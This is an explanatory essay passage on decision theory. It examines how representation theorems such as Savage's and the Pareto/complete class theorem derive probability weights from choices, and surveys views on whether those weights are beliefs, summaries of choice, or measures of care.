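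The axioms also keep the measurements consistent with each other. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the rain ticket and the wheel at 0.6, and between a dry-weather ticket and the wheel at 0.5. These numbers add up to 1.1. Now suppose a fair coin decides which of the two tickets she gets. Whatever the weather, she has one chance in two of dinner, so this is as good as the wheel at 0.5. But independence lets us replace each ticket with the wheel setting she finds equally good, which gives her a (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55 chance of dinner. She would have to be indifferent between a 0.5 and a 0.55 chance of a dinner she wants. To avoid this, her figure for dry weather must be 0.4. The argument assumes that she does not care whether the coin toss comes before or after the weather.

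*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) traces the general idea behind the method to Ramsey, who held that probability measures belief as a basis of action. On that view, the ticket experiment measures belief. Someone who rejects it will say that the experiment measures a preference between tickets, from which we may infer a belief if the agent has one and acts on it.

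The calculation also assumes that the dinner is worth the same to her in rain as in dry weather. *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops both this assumption and completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's theorem, and obtains only a set of probabilities, each paired with utilities that may vary from world to world.

### How Savage gets probabilities from bets

Savage does not use a roulette wheel. He imagines a man with two unbroken eggs, one brown and one white. We ask the man to pick one and offer him a dollar if it turns out to be good. Whatever happens, we will also replace both eggs with good ones, so that his breakfast does not depend on whether the original eggs were good. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one.

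This definition makes sense only if the man's choice does not depend on the size of the prize. Savage makes that a postulate and adds another, that at least one prize is worth having. Together with Savage's earlier postulates about preference, these imply that the man can rank all events by probability. The ranking is complete and transitive, and no event ranks below an impossible one. It also respects addition. If he would rather bet on rain than on snow, he should still prefer to bet on rain when both bets also pay the same consolation prize if the day stays dry.

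Savage turns the agent's ranking of events into numerical probabilities by dividing the world finely and comparing each event with collections of the pieces. Suppose the agent is going to toss a coin ten times and regards all 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails as equally probable. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 614 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 615 of them than on rain, then her probability of rain is between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or roughly between 0.5996 and 0.6006. With twenty tosses there are over a million sequences, and the interval is only about a millionth wide. As the number of tosses increases, the intervals narrow to a single number, which is her probability of rain.

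The coin plays the same role as Anscombe and Aumann's wheel, but nobody has to state its chances. Savage calls a coin fair for a person if she considers all sequences of a given length equally probable, which is a fact about her opinions. His theorem doesn't require a perfectly fair coin. He postulates that whenever B is less probable than C, the world can be divided into pieces so improbable that adding any one of them to B still leaves B less probable than C. He thinks this is easier to accept than the assumption that the world can be divided into arbitrarily many equally probable pieces, even though his postulate is logically somewhat stronger. It is enough to find a coin that can be tossed so many times that adding any particular sequence to B leaves B less probable than C.

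Once he has the probabilities, Savage treats options as lotteries and obtains utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. His theorem thus derives both probabilities and utilities, but it requires much more information about the agent than her choice of clothes. No finite list of worlds can satisfy his postulate about small pieces, so we must extend the table with just rain and dry weather by adding coin tosses or something similar. The agent must also have preferences among a vast number of options, most of which nobody will ever offer her.

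These preferences are hard to observe even in simple cases. Savage describes a man who feels hot and would most like a swim, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once he has chosen the swim, we cannot find out how he would have chosen between the shower and the beer, because being about to swim changes his situation. One remedy is to have him rank all three, then draw two at random and give him the one he ranked higher. When we use the theory as a standard for our own decisions, though, Savage thinks we need only ask ourselves what we would do. The Pareto theorem is less demanding because applying it requires only one efficient policy.

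### What the Pareto theorem borrows

Savage wrote in the preface to his second edition that careful study of admissibility, or Pareto efficiency, leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, though he cautioned that he did not mean the phrase with mathematical finality. The separating-line proof confirms part of his claim, but it takes the utilities as given.

Savage raised an objection to that starting point against Daniel Bernoulli, who held that money has a "moral worth" different from its cash value and that people maximise the expectation of this worth. Savage found it mystical to talk about moral worth apart from probability, and doubly so to then assume that it is the right quantity to average. A similar objection applies to the 7 in the weather table. If the 7 only records that the umbrella ranks between the coat and the shirt, then the umbrella's position on the graph and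 the weights are arbitrary. If it comes from an indifference at 0.7 on a roulette wheel, then the argument already relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Demski makes this borrowing explicit in *Complete Class*. He starts with only a ranking of the options in each world and applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem within each world to turn the ranking into numbers. But the theorem leaves the zero and unit free in each world separately, so we could multiply the dry column by ten and leave the rain column alone. The umbrella would then be worth 7 in the rain and 70 in dry weather, where the shirt would be worth 100. Preferences within each world would stay the same, but the weights on rain that support the umbrella would move from between 0.3 and 0.7 to between about 0.81 and 0.96. So the weights depend on how we match the two scales, and lotteries confined to one kind of weather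 don't determine the match. Anscombe and Aumann match the scales by assuming that the dinner is worth the same in both kinds of weather.

The Pareto theorem also uses known chances in its mixed policies. Demski proposes to remove both dependencies on known chances by making the coin flips part of the worlds. Each world splits into one where the coin lands heads and one where it lands tails, and a mixed policy becomes an ordinary policy that depends on the coin.

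This works well for independence, which Demski can derive from Pareto efficiency instead of assuming. Suppose that an agent prefers tea to coffee, but prefers "coffee if heads, milk if tails" to "tea if heads, milk if tails". That violates independence. Once heads and tails are separate worlds, it also violates Pareto efficiency, because the tea option is better if the coin lands heads and just as good if it lands tails. This assumes only that she still prefers tea to coffee when the coin has landed heads. Demski also drops continuity by using a theorem by Marcus Pivato about preferences that one can consider coordinate by coordinate, though some utilities may then be infinite.

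Replacing the mixed policies is harder. In Demski's own example, with options worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), a coin toss between the last two made (2, 2) inefficient. Now put the coin into the worlds and consider the policy that takes (1, 10) on heads and (10, 1) on tails:

| | First world, heads | First world, tails | Second world, heads | Second world, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
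| Follow the coin | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Following the coin is worse in two of the four worlds, so it is no longer a Pareto improvement on always taking (2, 2). No other policy is either, because (1, 10) and (10, 1) each yield only 1 in one of the original worlds, however the coin lands. Splitting the worlds therefore restores the counterexample that mixing had removed. Always taking (2, 2) is efficient, but no weights on the four worlds support it, because under any weights either always taking (1, 10) or always taking (10, 1) has an expected utility of at least 5.5.

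To get rid of it again, the agent must be willing to trade a loss on heads for a gain on tails within a single world. For instance, she must prefer "1 if heads, 10 if tails" to 2 either way. Demski seems to intend this, since he wants the utilities in each world to come from preferences over outcomes that depend on the coin. Those preferences will match averages taken with equal chances only if she treats heads and tails as interchangeable, which by Savage's definition means that she considers the coin fair.

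The stated numbers are therefore not needed. *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (2003) avoids them in a different way, by defining mixtures of options from the agent's preferences alone. These mixtures obey the same algebra as mixtures with objective chances. But something like a belief is still assumed at the start. If the agent's attitude to coins replaces the known chances, the Pareto theorem derives her weights on the weather partly from her opinions about coins, as Savage does.

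### Wentworth's objection to starting from lotteries

In an online discussion, Wentworth argued that the von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem cannot explain why an agent would have probabilities. The agent in the theorem chooses between lotteries whose probabilities are already specified. An agent deciding how to dress for the weather is given only the options and must work out for herself how likely rain is. In Wentworth's view, the theorem could explain the existence of expected utility maximisers only if all the probabilities involved were fundamental features of the world.

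Wentworth makes a related point about the usual defence of independence. Someone who violates the axiom may pay to throw a switch that exchanges one lottery for another, and later pay again to throw it back. This is a pure loss only if the stated chances are correct. A person who believes throwing the switch changes the chances could think both payments worthwhile. He compares the case to statistical arbitrage in finance, which, unlike true arbitrage, makes money only if the trader's model is right. He cites the collapse of the hedge fund Long Term Capital Management in the 1990s as a lesson in the difference.

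Another participant replied that a single source of objective chances is enough. If the agent has preferences between bets on that source and bets on anything else, we can work out which probabilities it must assign to everything else. This is Anscombe and Aumann's method. Wentworth accepted it, but he still worried that an agent need not have one component that estimates chances and another that chooses. Without that division, he argued, we have no good way to present the agent with a lottery whose chances it will accept as given.

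The worry is more pressing for agents that cannot be told the odds. Wentworth asks in what sense the bacterium *E. coli* approximates an expected utility maximiser and a rock does not. We cannot tell a bacterium that a wheel has a 0.7 chance of winning. At best, it might adapt to how often the wheel wins, and we would have to check whether it had.

Wentworth is right that a theorem cannot explain the probabilities it assumes. His preferred alternative does better in one respect, because the Pareto theorem yields weights on worlds whose probabilities nobody has stated. For example, we could treat a bacterium's growth as its utility and its possible surroundings as worlds, then look for weights that fit the way it moves, without offering it any lotteries. We would still need a reason to measure its success by average growth, and some way for it to mix its options. Any weights that fit would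 describe how the bacterium trades growth in one environment against growth in another, and it could make that trade without having any estimate of which environment it is in.

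## Four views of what the weights are

A bacterium's movements may fit some set of weights even if the bacterium has no estimate of its surroundings. Whether the weights that fit a person's choices are degrees of belief depends on what it takes to have a degree of belief. In one tradition, being disposed to make the right choices is enough. In another, belief is a separate state of mind, and choices are at best evidence of it. Many economists use the weights only to summarise what people choose, and some decision theorists think the weights partly reflect how much an agent cares about each world.

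### Belief as a disposition to choose

In the 1920s Ramsey asked what it could mean to believe something to degree two thirds. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, quotes his answer that the degree of a belief is one of its causal properties, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Ramsey rejected the view that it measures the strength of a feeling, because we often have hardly any feeling about the things we are surest of, such as that the kitchen floor will hold. Bruno de Finetti turned a similar idea into a measuring procedure. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if it rains. If the neighbour is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 90 cents, her degree of belief in rain is 0.9.

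Later philosophers developed this into *functionalism*, which identifies a mental state by its typical causes and effects. If the neighbour puts on her coat, pays 90 cents for the ticket and changes her mind when the forecast changes, a functionalist would say that this is all it takes for her to be confident of rain, just as keeping and displaying the time is all it takes for a device to be a clock.

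The most developed version is David Lewis's, which Elliott sets out step by step in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (2021). Lewis started from common-sense psychology and thought that, once tidied up, it would look a lot like Bayesian decision theory. On this theory, people have beliefs and desires that come in degrees, choose roughly what has the highest expected utility, and roughly condition on what their senses tell them. A person's beliefs and desires are then the physical states, presumably brain states, that come closest to behaving as the theory describes.

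On this view, a representation theorem may not be enough to identify a person's degrees of belief, even if her choices satisfy Savage's axioms, so that only one set of probabilities fits them. Lewis denied that choices settle what a person believes, even together with a complete record of her sensory evidence. A woman who wears a coat under a grey sky may think that coats keep off the rain and want to stay dry, or she may think that wearing a coat in the rain brings bad luck and want bad luck. Lewis therefore ruled out some systems of belief and desire from the start as ineligible.

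Elliott sides with Lewis and doubts that, on any plausible account, the theorems show that choices determine beliefs. The weather table illustrates the difficulty. Listing the coat as worth 10 in the rain already assumes what the agent wants and what she thinks coats do, so the proof depends on a prior interpretation of her.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raised a different problem in 2007 by imagining a Zen monk who has given up all preferences. He doesn't mind getting wet, and no ticket is worth anything to him, so we can't infer what he expects from his choices. Yet he can look at the clouds and think that it will probably rain. If degrees of belief are dispositions to choose in certain ways, the monk has none, which seems false.

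Lewis's functionalism can accommodate the monk because it describes typical agents and allows for unusual individuals. He counts as confident of rain if he is in the brain state that grey clouds usually produce in people and that usually sends them back indoors for a coat, even though the state has no such effect on him. According to Elliott, critics now often dismiss out of hand the view that preferences are the key to understanding degrees of belief. They object that it reduces the mind to behaviour, denies that beliefs are real, or is open to counterexamples such as the monk.

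But Lewis's answer makes what the monk believes depend on his brain and on how that kind of brain state works in other people. A functionalist who gives this answer can no longer say that the weights we work out from one person's choices simply are her beliefs. The answer also helps little with an agent unlike any other, since there is no typical case for that agent.

### Belief as a state behind the choice

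Meacham and Weisberg argue that belief is connected to things other than preference. In their example, someone knows that a cockroach is harmless but, out of fear, leaves the room rather than brush it off her desk. Beliefs also interact with anger, perception and memory, so it would be surprising if their connection with preference alone settled what a person believes.

They argue against the claim that representation theorems define degrees of belief and utility, and against the claim that the theorems justify the rule that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

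They offer a dilemma against the claim about definition. Suppose first that it is a factual claim that people satisfy the axioms and that the theorem's probabilities describe their actual beliefs. The evidence is against this. Many shoppers will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although they save ten dollars either way. In experiments, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people consistently violate Savage's version of the independence axiom. The theory could be made to fit the shoppers by counting the thrill of a bargain as part of utility, but if utility includes every impulse and bias, it is only whatever belief leaves unexplained in our preferences, and the advice to maximise it gives no guidance.

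Weakening the factual claim doesn't help much. One weaker claim is that people satisfy the axioms approximately. Meacham and Weisberg reply that rival theories, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, are better approximations, and that a rough fit cannot provide the precise definition that was wanted. Another is that the theorem's probabilities *would* be our beliefs if we did satisfy the axioms. There is no evidence for this either, because nobody has ever met a person who satisfies them. Meacham and Weisberg compare this claim to the claim that a perfect utilitarian would have no bodily desires.

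The other option is to make the claim true by definition, so that "degree of belief" means whatever number the theorem supplies. No experiment could then refute it. But most people violate the axioms, so they would have no degrees of belief in this sense. Anyone who did have them would automatically maximise expected utility, so decision theory would be no use as a source of advice.

The claim about justification usually rests on a short argument. Our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. If they do, we can be represented as having probabilistic beliefs and maximising expected utility. So we ought to have such beliefs and maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg show that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of old whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. If his choices match those of a puritan with consistent preferences,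 he has satisfied every axiom, even though he hasn't done what his own desires recommend.

Repairing the argument requires adding the premise that when a unique representation exists, it correctly describes the agent's beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg call this premise Representation Accuracy. It faces the same dilemma, since no evidence supports it as a psychological claim, and treating it as a definition makes the conclusion trivial.

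David Christensen tried to replace the premise with a norm that someone more confident of rain than of snow ought to prefer staking a prize on rain. But this norm constrains only the order of her beliefs. Lyle Zynda's rescaled beliefs keep that order, so they also satisfy the norm, even though they break the laws of probability.

Meacham and Weisberg's arguments succeed against anyone who infers beliefs from preferences alone. They are weaker against Lewis, who also uses evidence to identify beliefs and can treat the cockroach as an exception. But Lewis doesn't derive beliefs from a representation theorem, so his view doesn't help anyone who hopes to prove that the weights are beliefs.

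#### Starting from belief instead

If degrees of belief are separate from preferences, decision theory could start from them and derive what an agent should prefer, which is Easwaran's project. He objects that on the orthodox reading, having certain probabilities and utilities just is having preferences that match them, so "choose the option with the highest expected utility" cannot be advice. He also notes that many philosophers think belief aims at truth. James Joyce had already argued that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability for the sake of being close to the truth, but his argument does not connect them to action, and Easwaran wants to supply that connection.

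He starts with dominance, which requires an agent to prefer an option that is better in every world. He then adds cases where she ought to be indifferent, and reasons that if she ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, she ought to prefer A to C. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally probable, and that swapping an option's outcomes between equally probable worlds makes it neither better nor worse. A new cape is worth 8 in the rain and 3 in dry weather, a threadbare cape is worth 7 and 2, and a sun hat is worth 2 and 7. The new cape dominates the threadbare one, which is as good as the sun hat because swapping its outcomes gives the hat's. So the agent should prefer the new cape to the sun hat, even though the hat is better in dry weather. The new cape also has the higher expected utility, 5.5 compared with 4.5 for the hat.

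Easwaran starts from the agent's probabilities and uses them to compare options that efficiency alone cannot rank, whereas the Pareto theorem starts from an efficient choice and finds weights. He adds further indifferences in stages and checks that no later stage reverses an earlier ranking. His ordering may still leave some pairs unranked, which suits an agent like the one who cannot compare the Fabergé egg with the wedding album.

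This approach needs an account of what the probabilities measure. *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Elliott 2024) uses length as the model. We can put numbers on lengths because laying two rods end to end corresponds to adding their numbers. Numbers for belief must likewise correspond to some structure. That structure might lie within the beliefs themselves, for example in how a person ranks propositions by confidence, or in how her beliefs, desires and preferences fit together.

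Elliott prefers to look at how the three fit together, because Bayesian theories rely on differences that the usual rankings of confidence have trouble capturing. Someone who is more confident of rain than of dry weather might have a degree of belief in rain of 0.55 or 0.9. The ranking is the same in both cases, but she should carry the umbrella at 0.55 and wear the coat at 0.9.

Someone who thinks belief is separate from choice can reply that Savage's comparisons with coin tosses don't need bets. We can ask the agent whether she is more confident of rain or of a given set of sequences of heads and tails. With enough tosses, her answers fix a number for her confidence in rain, if we assume that her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Meacham and Weisberg also point to effects of belief other than choice. You can decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George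 W. Bush being an alien, but you would need longer to decide between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. They suggest that the size of the gap between your degrees of belief helps explain the difference in time.

### A summary of choices

Economists often treat the weights only as a way to describe and predict choices. In the 1940s, Milton Friedman and Savage compared people who choose among risks to an expert billiard player. We can predict his shots by assuming that he calculates the best angles and speeds, even though he doesn't. Similarly, an economist can use weights of 0.5 and 0.5 to describe the man who carries his umbrella out of habit, without claiming anything about his mind.

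This reading has the advantage of claiming only what the theorems prove. It also covers cases where nobody would look for beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg mention that theorists have used expected utility to model neurons and solitary animals, and such a model can be useful even if we haven't decided whether a neuron has beliefs.

They object that under this reading the theorem adds nothing. If "people ought to choose as if they maximised expected utility" means only that their preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, then we assumed the conclusion before we proved the theorem. Similarly, if mixing is allowed, saying that the umbrella maximises expected utility for some positive weights only restates that it is efficient.

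An economist can fairly answer that a restatement may still be useful for calculation. Weights are easier to work with than a list of every undominated policy, and Wald's theorems let statisticians find good procedures by trying different weights. But the weights may not predict the man's next choice. Suppose the shop starts selling a poncho worth 9 in the rain and 4 in dry weather. With a weight on rain of 0.5, the umbrella is still better, 7 against 6.5, but with 0.65 the poncho is better, 7.25 against 7. Both weights fit the man's past choice. The theorem doesn't determine which to use, and it doesn't guarantee that his next choice will fit any of the weights that fit the past one.

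#### Behaviourists and mentalists

The wider dispute in economics is about what words like "belief" refer to in a model. Behaviourists take them as shorthand for patterns of choice. Mentalists think they refer to real states of mind that help to produce the choices, so a model can predict every choice correctly and still be wrong about the person's state of mind.

A behaviourist can tell the man and his neighbour apart by looking at more choices, because only the neighbour switches to a coat when the forecast rises to 90 per cent. A mentalist will reply that the obvious reason to vary the forecast is that forecasts change what people expect. The neighbour's belief also explains more than her choices, such as her surprise when the day stays dry.

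The mentalist has the stronger argument when the aim is to explain what somebody does, but the behaviourist's account may work just as well for describing how thousands of households respond to a price. Meacham and Weisberg note that even someone who treats beliefs as constructs, and doubts that unobservable states are real, must use data to choose which states to put in a theory. They think the data favour rivals of expected utility.

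Perhaps the theorems can bridge the gap by defining "utility" and "subjective probability" in terms of preferences. Cozic and Hill's *Representation theorems and the semantics of decision-theoretic concepts* (2015) examines this idea using philosophical theories of what theoretical terms mean. According to one such theory, a word like "gene" means whatever plays a certain part in biology, so biologists could use it before they had seen a gene. Elliott cites Cozic and Hill for the suggestion that representation theorems provide a foundation for defining degrees of belief in the same way, by the part they play in producing choices.

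A definition like this works best when exactly one thing fits it. Savage's theorem guarantees this for the probabilities, at least among functions that obey the laws of probability and are used to calculate expected utility. The Pareto theorem doesn't guarantee it for the weights, since any number from 0.3 to 0.7 fits the description "the weight on rain for which taking the umbrella maximises the weighted sum". So even if Savage's theorem defines a concept of probability, the Pareto theorem cannot define one from a single choice. Meacham and Weisberg would add that a definition must preserve enough of the old concept to be about the same thing. They think that defining belief by representation theorem fails this test because it would leave most people without beliefs.

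### Weights that include how much the agent cares

Weights of 0.7 on rain and 0.3 on dry weather can reflect how likely the agent thinks rain is, how much she cares about rainy days, or both, because her choices depend only on the product of weight and utility. She might think rain has a 70 per cent chance and care equally about both kinds of day. Or she might give rain a 10 per cent chance and care 21 times as much about how a rainy day goes. The products are then 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 for rain and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for dry weather, which scale to 0.7 and 0.3 when made to sum to one. Any positive probabilities will produce the same weights if we choose the right amounts of care.

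New evidence doesn't separate likelihood from care. In the earlier table of degrees of belief, a grey sky was three times as probable given rain as given dry weather. Seeing a grey sky therefore triples the ratio of the weights, from 7:3 to 7:1, whether the original ratio came from likelihood or care.

Decision theorists call this problem *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the same outcome has different utilities in different worlds. Meacham and Weisberg point out that the standard representation theorems rule it out by assumption, and so misdescribe agents who have such utilities, as people arguably do. They also find it implausible that rationality forbids such utilities.

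A group of writers online has taken the idea much further. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a post by Wei Dai, lists four things that weights on possible worlds might be:

- beliefs about which world is the only real one
- beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in
- measures of how real each world is
- measures of how much one cares about each world, all of them being real

Dai leans towards the last view, which other writers call a *caring measure*. His main reason is that if the weights are beliefs, they should express total ignorance before the agent observes anything, but any particular set of weights seems to contain information. For example, one might weight worlds by how likely a computer is to produce them from random input, but these weights depend on the choice of computer, and the agent has seen nothing that favours one computer over another. Arbitrary weights look like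 a mistake if they are beliefs, but they are less troubling if they are values, because people may care about what they like.

The proposal also suits *updateless decision theory*, which Dai had put forward. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best by its original weights. When it sees a grey sky, it does what the policy prescribes for a grey sky, but still gives weight to the worlds where the sky is clear. This makes little sense if the weights are beliefs, since the agent can see that the sky is grey, but more sense if the agent still cares what happens in the other worlds. Dai regards ordinary Bayesian updating as an approximation to the updateless approach that works in most situations. Some philosophers of quantum mechanics similarly read the probabilities in the many-worlds interpretation, in which every result of a measurement occurs on some branch, as how much to care about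 each branch.

A commenter on Dai's post objected that belief then becomes a matter of taste. A creationist and an atheist would differ only in which worlds they cared about. Worse, anyone could adopt "wishful thinking" weights that favor worlds where everything turns out well, and stop worrying. Dai replied that people cannot choose what they care about, any more than they can make themselves happy by declaring that every outcome has infinite utility. He asked whether the commenter, if convinced that all possible worlds are real, would put all his money into lottery tickets. If not, the commenter already cares more about the simple, orderly worlds in which tickets mostly lose.

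The commenter granted the point but raised another. When he was younger he had tried wishing for things, and they hadn't happened. He took that as evidence about the kind of world he was in, whatever he cared about. Dai's reply explains why he won't buy the tickets, but it explains less well why he expects to lose. Dai wondered whether that expectation might just be how it feels from the inside to care about worlds in proportion to their simplicity.

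Later writers in this group still disagree about how much to care about each world. *Probabilities are not the right concept* argues that a 10 per cent probability of rain tomorrow doesn't refer to any tangible fact about the world. A companion post, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, treats the choice of which versions of oneself to help more as a personal value judgement. It rejects Scott Garrabrant's proposal that one should care about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity, partly because the proposal has paradoxical consequences.

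The modest version of this view holds that the weights reflect both likelihood and care. It assumes only the multiplication in the formula, and choices alone cannot refute it. The version in which the weights reflect care alone requires all possible worlds to be real, a far larger claim that no theorem about Pareto efficiency supports.

### What each view predicts

The views give different answers to the four questions about the weights.

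| What the weights are | Does the agent hold them internally? | Must they obey the laws of probability? | Must the agent update them? | Must they match frequencies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions to choose | Yes, if some state of the agent plays the role of belief | They do automatically where the theorem applies | Choosing differently after the evidence already counts as updating | No, but a state that never responded to evidence would hardly be a belief |
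| Evidence of a separate state | Perhaps, and choices alone cannot settle it | Only if some further argument shows that belief must | Only if some further argument shows it, since a good policy is not enough | Beliefs should take known frequencies into account, but the weights may not reflect the beliefs |
| A summary of choices | The question does not arise | The modeller scales them that way | The modeller may condition, and the agent need do nothing | No, though a mismatch can be a sign of poor choices |
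| Likelihood mixed with care | Perhaps, as one quantity or as two | The scaled products do, but amounts of care need not | No, if it still cares about worlds that the evidence rules out | No, because care can make up the difference |

The first row covers more than one position. Someone who thinks that choices are all there is to belief must accept that even a lookup table, which lists what to do after each observation, has beliefs. Lewis can require more than the right choices, because he also considers what kind of state produces them.

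The views can differ widely about the man who always carries an umbrella. Where he lives it rains one day in ten, and at that frequency the shirt has an expected utility of 9 and the umbrella 7. Carrying the umbrella maximizes expected utility only if the weight on rain is from 0.3 to 0.7. If belief is only a disposition to choose, he greatly overestimates the chance of rain. If belief is a separate state, he may know the local weather well and carry the umbrella without thinking about it. An economist who wants only a summary can keep the weight of 0.5 and, if asked, advise him to leave the umbrella at home. But that advice could be wrong if he cares more about how rainy days go than the table reflects. If he cares four times as much and expects rain one day in ten, the weight on rain is about 0.31, and the umbrella is the right choice for him.

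## Whether the agent represents the weights internally

Suppose the neighbour's degrees of belief are those in the earlier table of rain and sky. She writes her policy on a card and tapes it to the man's front door: coat if the sky is grey, umbrella if it is clear. The card is a two-line lookup table and contains no probabilities. Given her beliefs and preferences, this is the best of the nine policies, and it is just as good when he follows the card without thinking about rain.

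We can still find weights that fit what he does. Among the grey-sky worlds, the rainy ones must have at least 0.7 of the weight, and among the clear-sky worlds they must have between 0.3 and 0.7. But Pareto efficiency depends only on the utility a policy yields in each world, so it makes no difference to efficiency whether he reads a card or calculates.

Nobody need have had the weights in their head, not even the neighbour who wrote the card. The man could try each of the nine policies for a few years, note his average satisfaction with each, and keep the best one. This would give him nine averages, none of which is a probability of rain.

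### What it costs to calculate

An agent need not calculate expected utilities to maximise them. An exercise in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks why calculating them can even be a mistake. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, so that the umbrella has an expected utility of 7 and the coat and shirt 5 each. If the time and effort of working this out reduce the neighbour's utility by half a unit, then calculating first and taking the umbrella is worth 6.5, which is less than taking the umbrella without calculating. The same holds in general, because calculating can only lead her to an option she already had, and she loses some utility by doing it.

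She still needs a way to choose the umbrella. If she picked one of the three options at random, she would get about 5.7 on average, so she would do better to calculate. Schwarz suggests that habits, instincts and rules of thumb may be efficient ways to maximise expected utility. The man who takes his umbrella out of habit gets the full 7 without calculating.

Storing a weight for every world would also take a lot of memory. An agent with opinions about 50 logically independent propositions has to distinguish 2⁵⁰ worlds, more than a quadrillion. Designers of artificial agents avoid storing a number for each one, for example by assuming that two propositions are independent given a third. The agent can then calculate a world's weight when it needs it. People may do something similar. *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* (Rowbottom 2021) explains degrees of belief partly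 by our dispositions to form mental representations. So an agent can use probabilities without storing a list of them.

### The same choice from a range of beliefs

An agent may also have beliefs about rain that no single number captures. Asked how likely rain is, she might say between 0.2 and 0.8 and refuse to be more exact. We could model her with a set of probability functions, one for each number in that range. She could then find each option's lowest expected utility across the set and choose the option for which it is highest.

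| | Rain at 0.2 | Rain at 0.5 | Rain at 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Umbrella | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Shirt | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Coin flip between coat and shirt | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She takes the umbrella, and so does an agent with the single weight 0.5. If we observe only this choice, we cannot tell the two agents apart.

In her full ranking, she prefers the coin flip, at 5, to both the coat and the shirt, at 2 each. No agent with a single weight can have this preference, because the coin flip's expected utility would then be the average of the coat's and the shirt's, and an average cannot be higher than both numbers.

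In 2024 Anthony DiGiovanni began an online discussion about whether the complete class theorem counts against imprecise beliefs like hers. Another participant thought that, given its assumptions, the theorem is an argument against anything other than maximising expected utility with precise probabilities. DiGiovanni replied that it is an argument only against policies that *no* weights can represent after the fact. An agent with imprecise beliefs can avoid those policies, and he gave as examples the worst-case rule and a rule that minimises regret, the amount by which an option falls short of the best one available.

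His critic objected that such rules can select an option that is tolerable under every probability function in the agent's set but best under none. In the weather table, for example, if the agent considers only 0.2 and 0.8, the worst-case rule still selects the umbrella, although the shirt is better at 0.2 and the coat is better at 0.8. DiGiovanni answered that the set should include everything in between, since it would be odd to be torn between 0.2 and 0.8 and yet confident that 0.5 is wrong. He thought one could show that, if the set does include these values and mixed policies are available, the selected option is best under some member of the set. He had no proof ready, but the critic agreed and thought that a convexity argument like the one with the separating line would prove it.

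The critic's better point was about preferences and sequences of choices. Suppose the coat and the shirt each come with a sandwich worth 1, but the coin flip does not. Each morning, chance decides whether the agent chooses between the coat and the coin flip or between the shirt and the coin flip. With the sandwich, the coat and the shirt are each worth 3 in the worst case, so she always chooses the coin flip and averages 5 in either kind of weather. If she had always taken the coat or the shirt instead, she would have averaged 6 in either kind of weather. Her policy is therefore inefficient, and no positive weights support it.

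Schwarz describes a similar case. An agent whose confidence in some proposition spans 0.2 to 0.8 is offered a bet that wins her £1.40 if the proposition is true and loses her £1 if it is false, and then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. On a common view, she may refuse each bet, but if she refuses both, she misses a guaranteed gain of 40 pence.

DiGiovanni was not convinced by the argument about sequences. An agent can avoid the trap by ranking whole policies at the outset, instead of applying the worst-case rule separately to each choice. Accepting the sandwich every time is worth 6 in the worst case and the coin flip is worth 5, so she would plan to accept the sandwich. But the weight of 0.5 also fits that plan, so we can no longer tell from her behavior that her beliefs are a range.

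The two also disagreed about what kind of reason the theorem provides. The critic thought it gives us a reason to have probabilities and maximise expected utility, and that there is no comparable reason to adopt the rivals. He said one might as well pray to the Sun for guidance and point out that some Sun-worshippers happen to choose efficiently. DiGiovanni replied that such a reason should persuade him only if it showed that his rule loses something by his own standards, or established which weights he should adopt. DiGiovanni is right that the theorem does not single out any weights. But the critic is also right that the worst-case rule can go wrong when an agent applies it one choice at a time, as people often do.

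### Many decisions and one model of the weather

A card with two lines is easy to store, but Wentworth and Kwa suggest that this changes when an agent makes many decisions, each with different information. Kwa imagines ten copies of one person in Berkeley, all looking for a good restaurant. One has Google reviews, another has delivery ratings, and a third has only anecdotes from friends. If there were only one decision, we could describe the person as caring about the reviews themselves, without mentioning the restaurants. With many decisions, the possible combinations of reviews multiply, while there is still only one set of restaurants. Eventually, the argument goes, a description in terms of restaurants and their probable quality becomes more compact than one in terms of reviews.

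Representing the weights may not save the agent any space. Suppose there are ten worlds and three decisions, and that before each decision the agent reads a different instrument with four possible readings. If each world fixes what every instrument shows, at most ten of the 64 combinations of readings ever occur. Since each decision uses only one instrument, the agent can manage with three cards of four lines each, where each line gives the choice to make for one reading. A model of the worlds would be longer than these twelve lines, because it would need ten weights, the reading of each instrument in each world, the utilities of the options and a method of calculation.

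The argument also relies on a claim about behaviour. If an agent makes only one decision, nearly any way of valuing its options in light of an observation is also consistent with it caring about the underlying world. Wentworth thought this should stop being true when the agent makes many decisions, so that describing it as having a model of the world would rule out some behaviour. He said he had not found an example to prove this.

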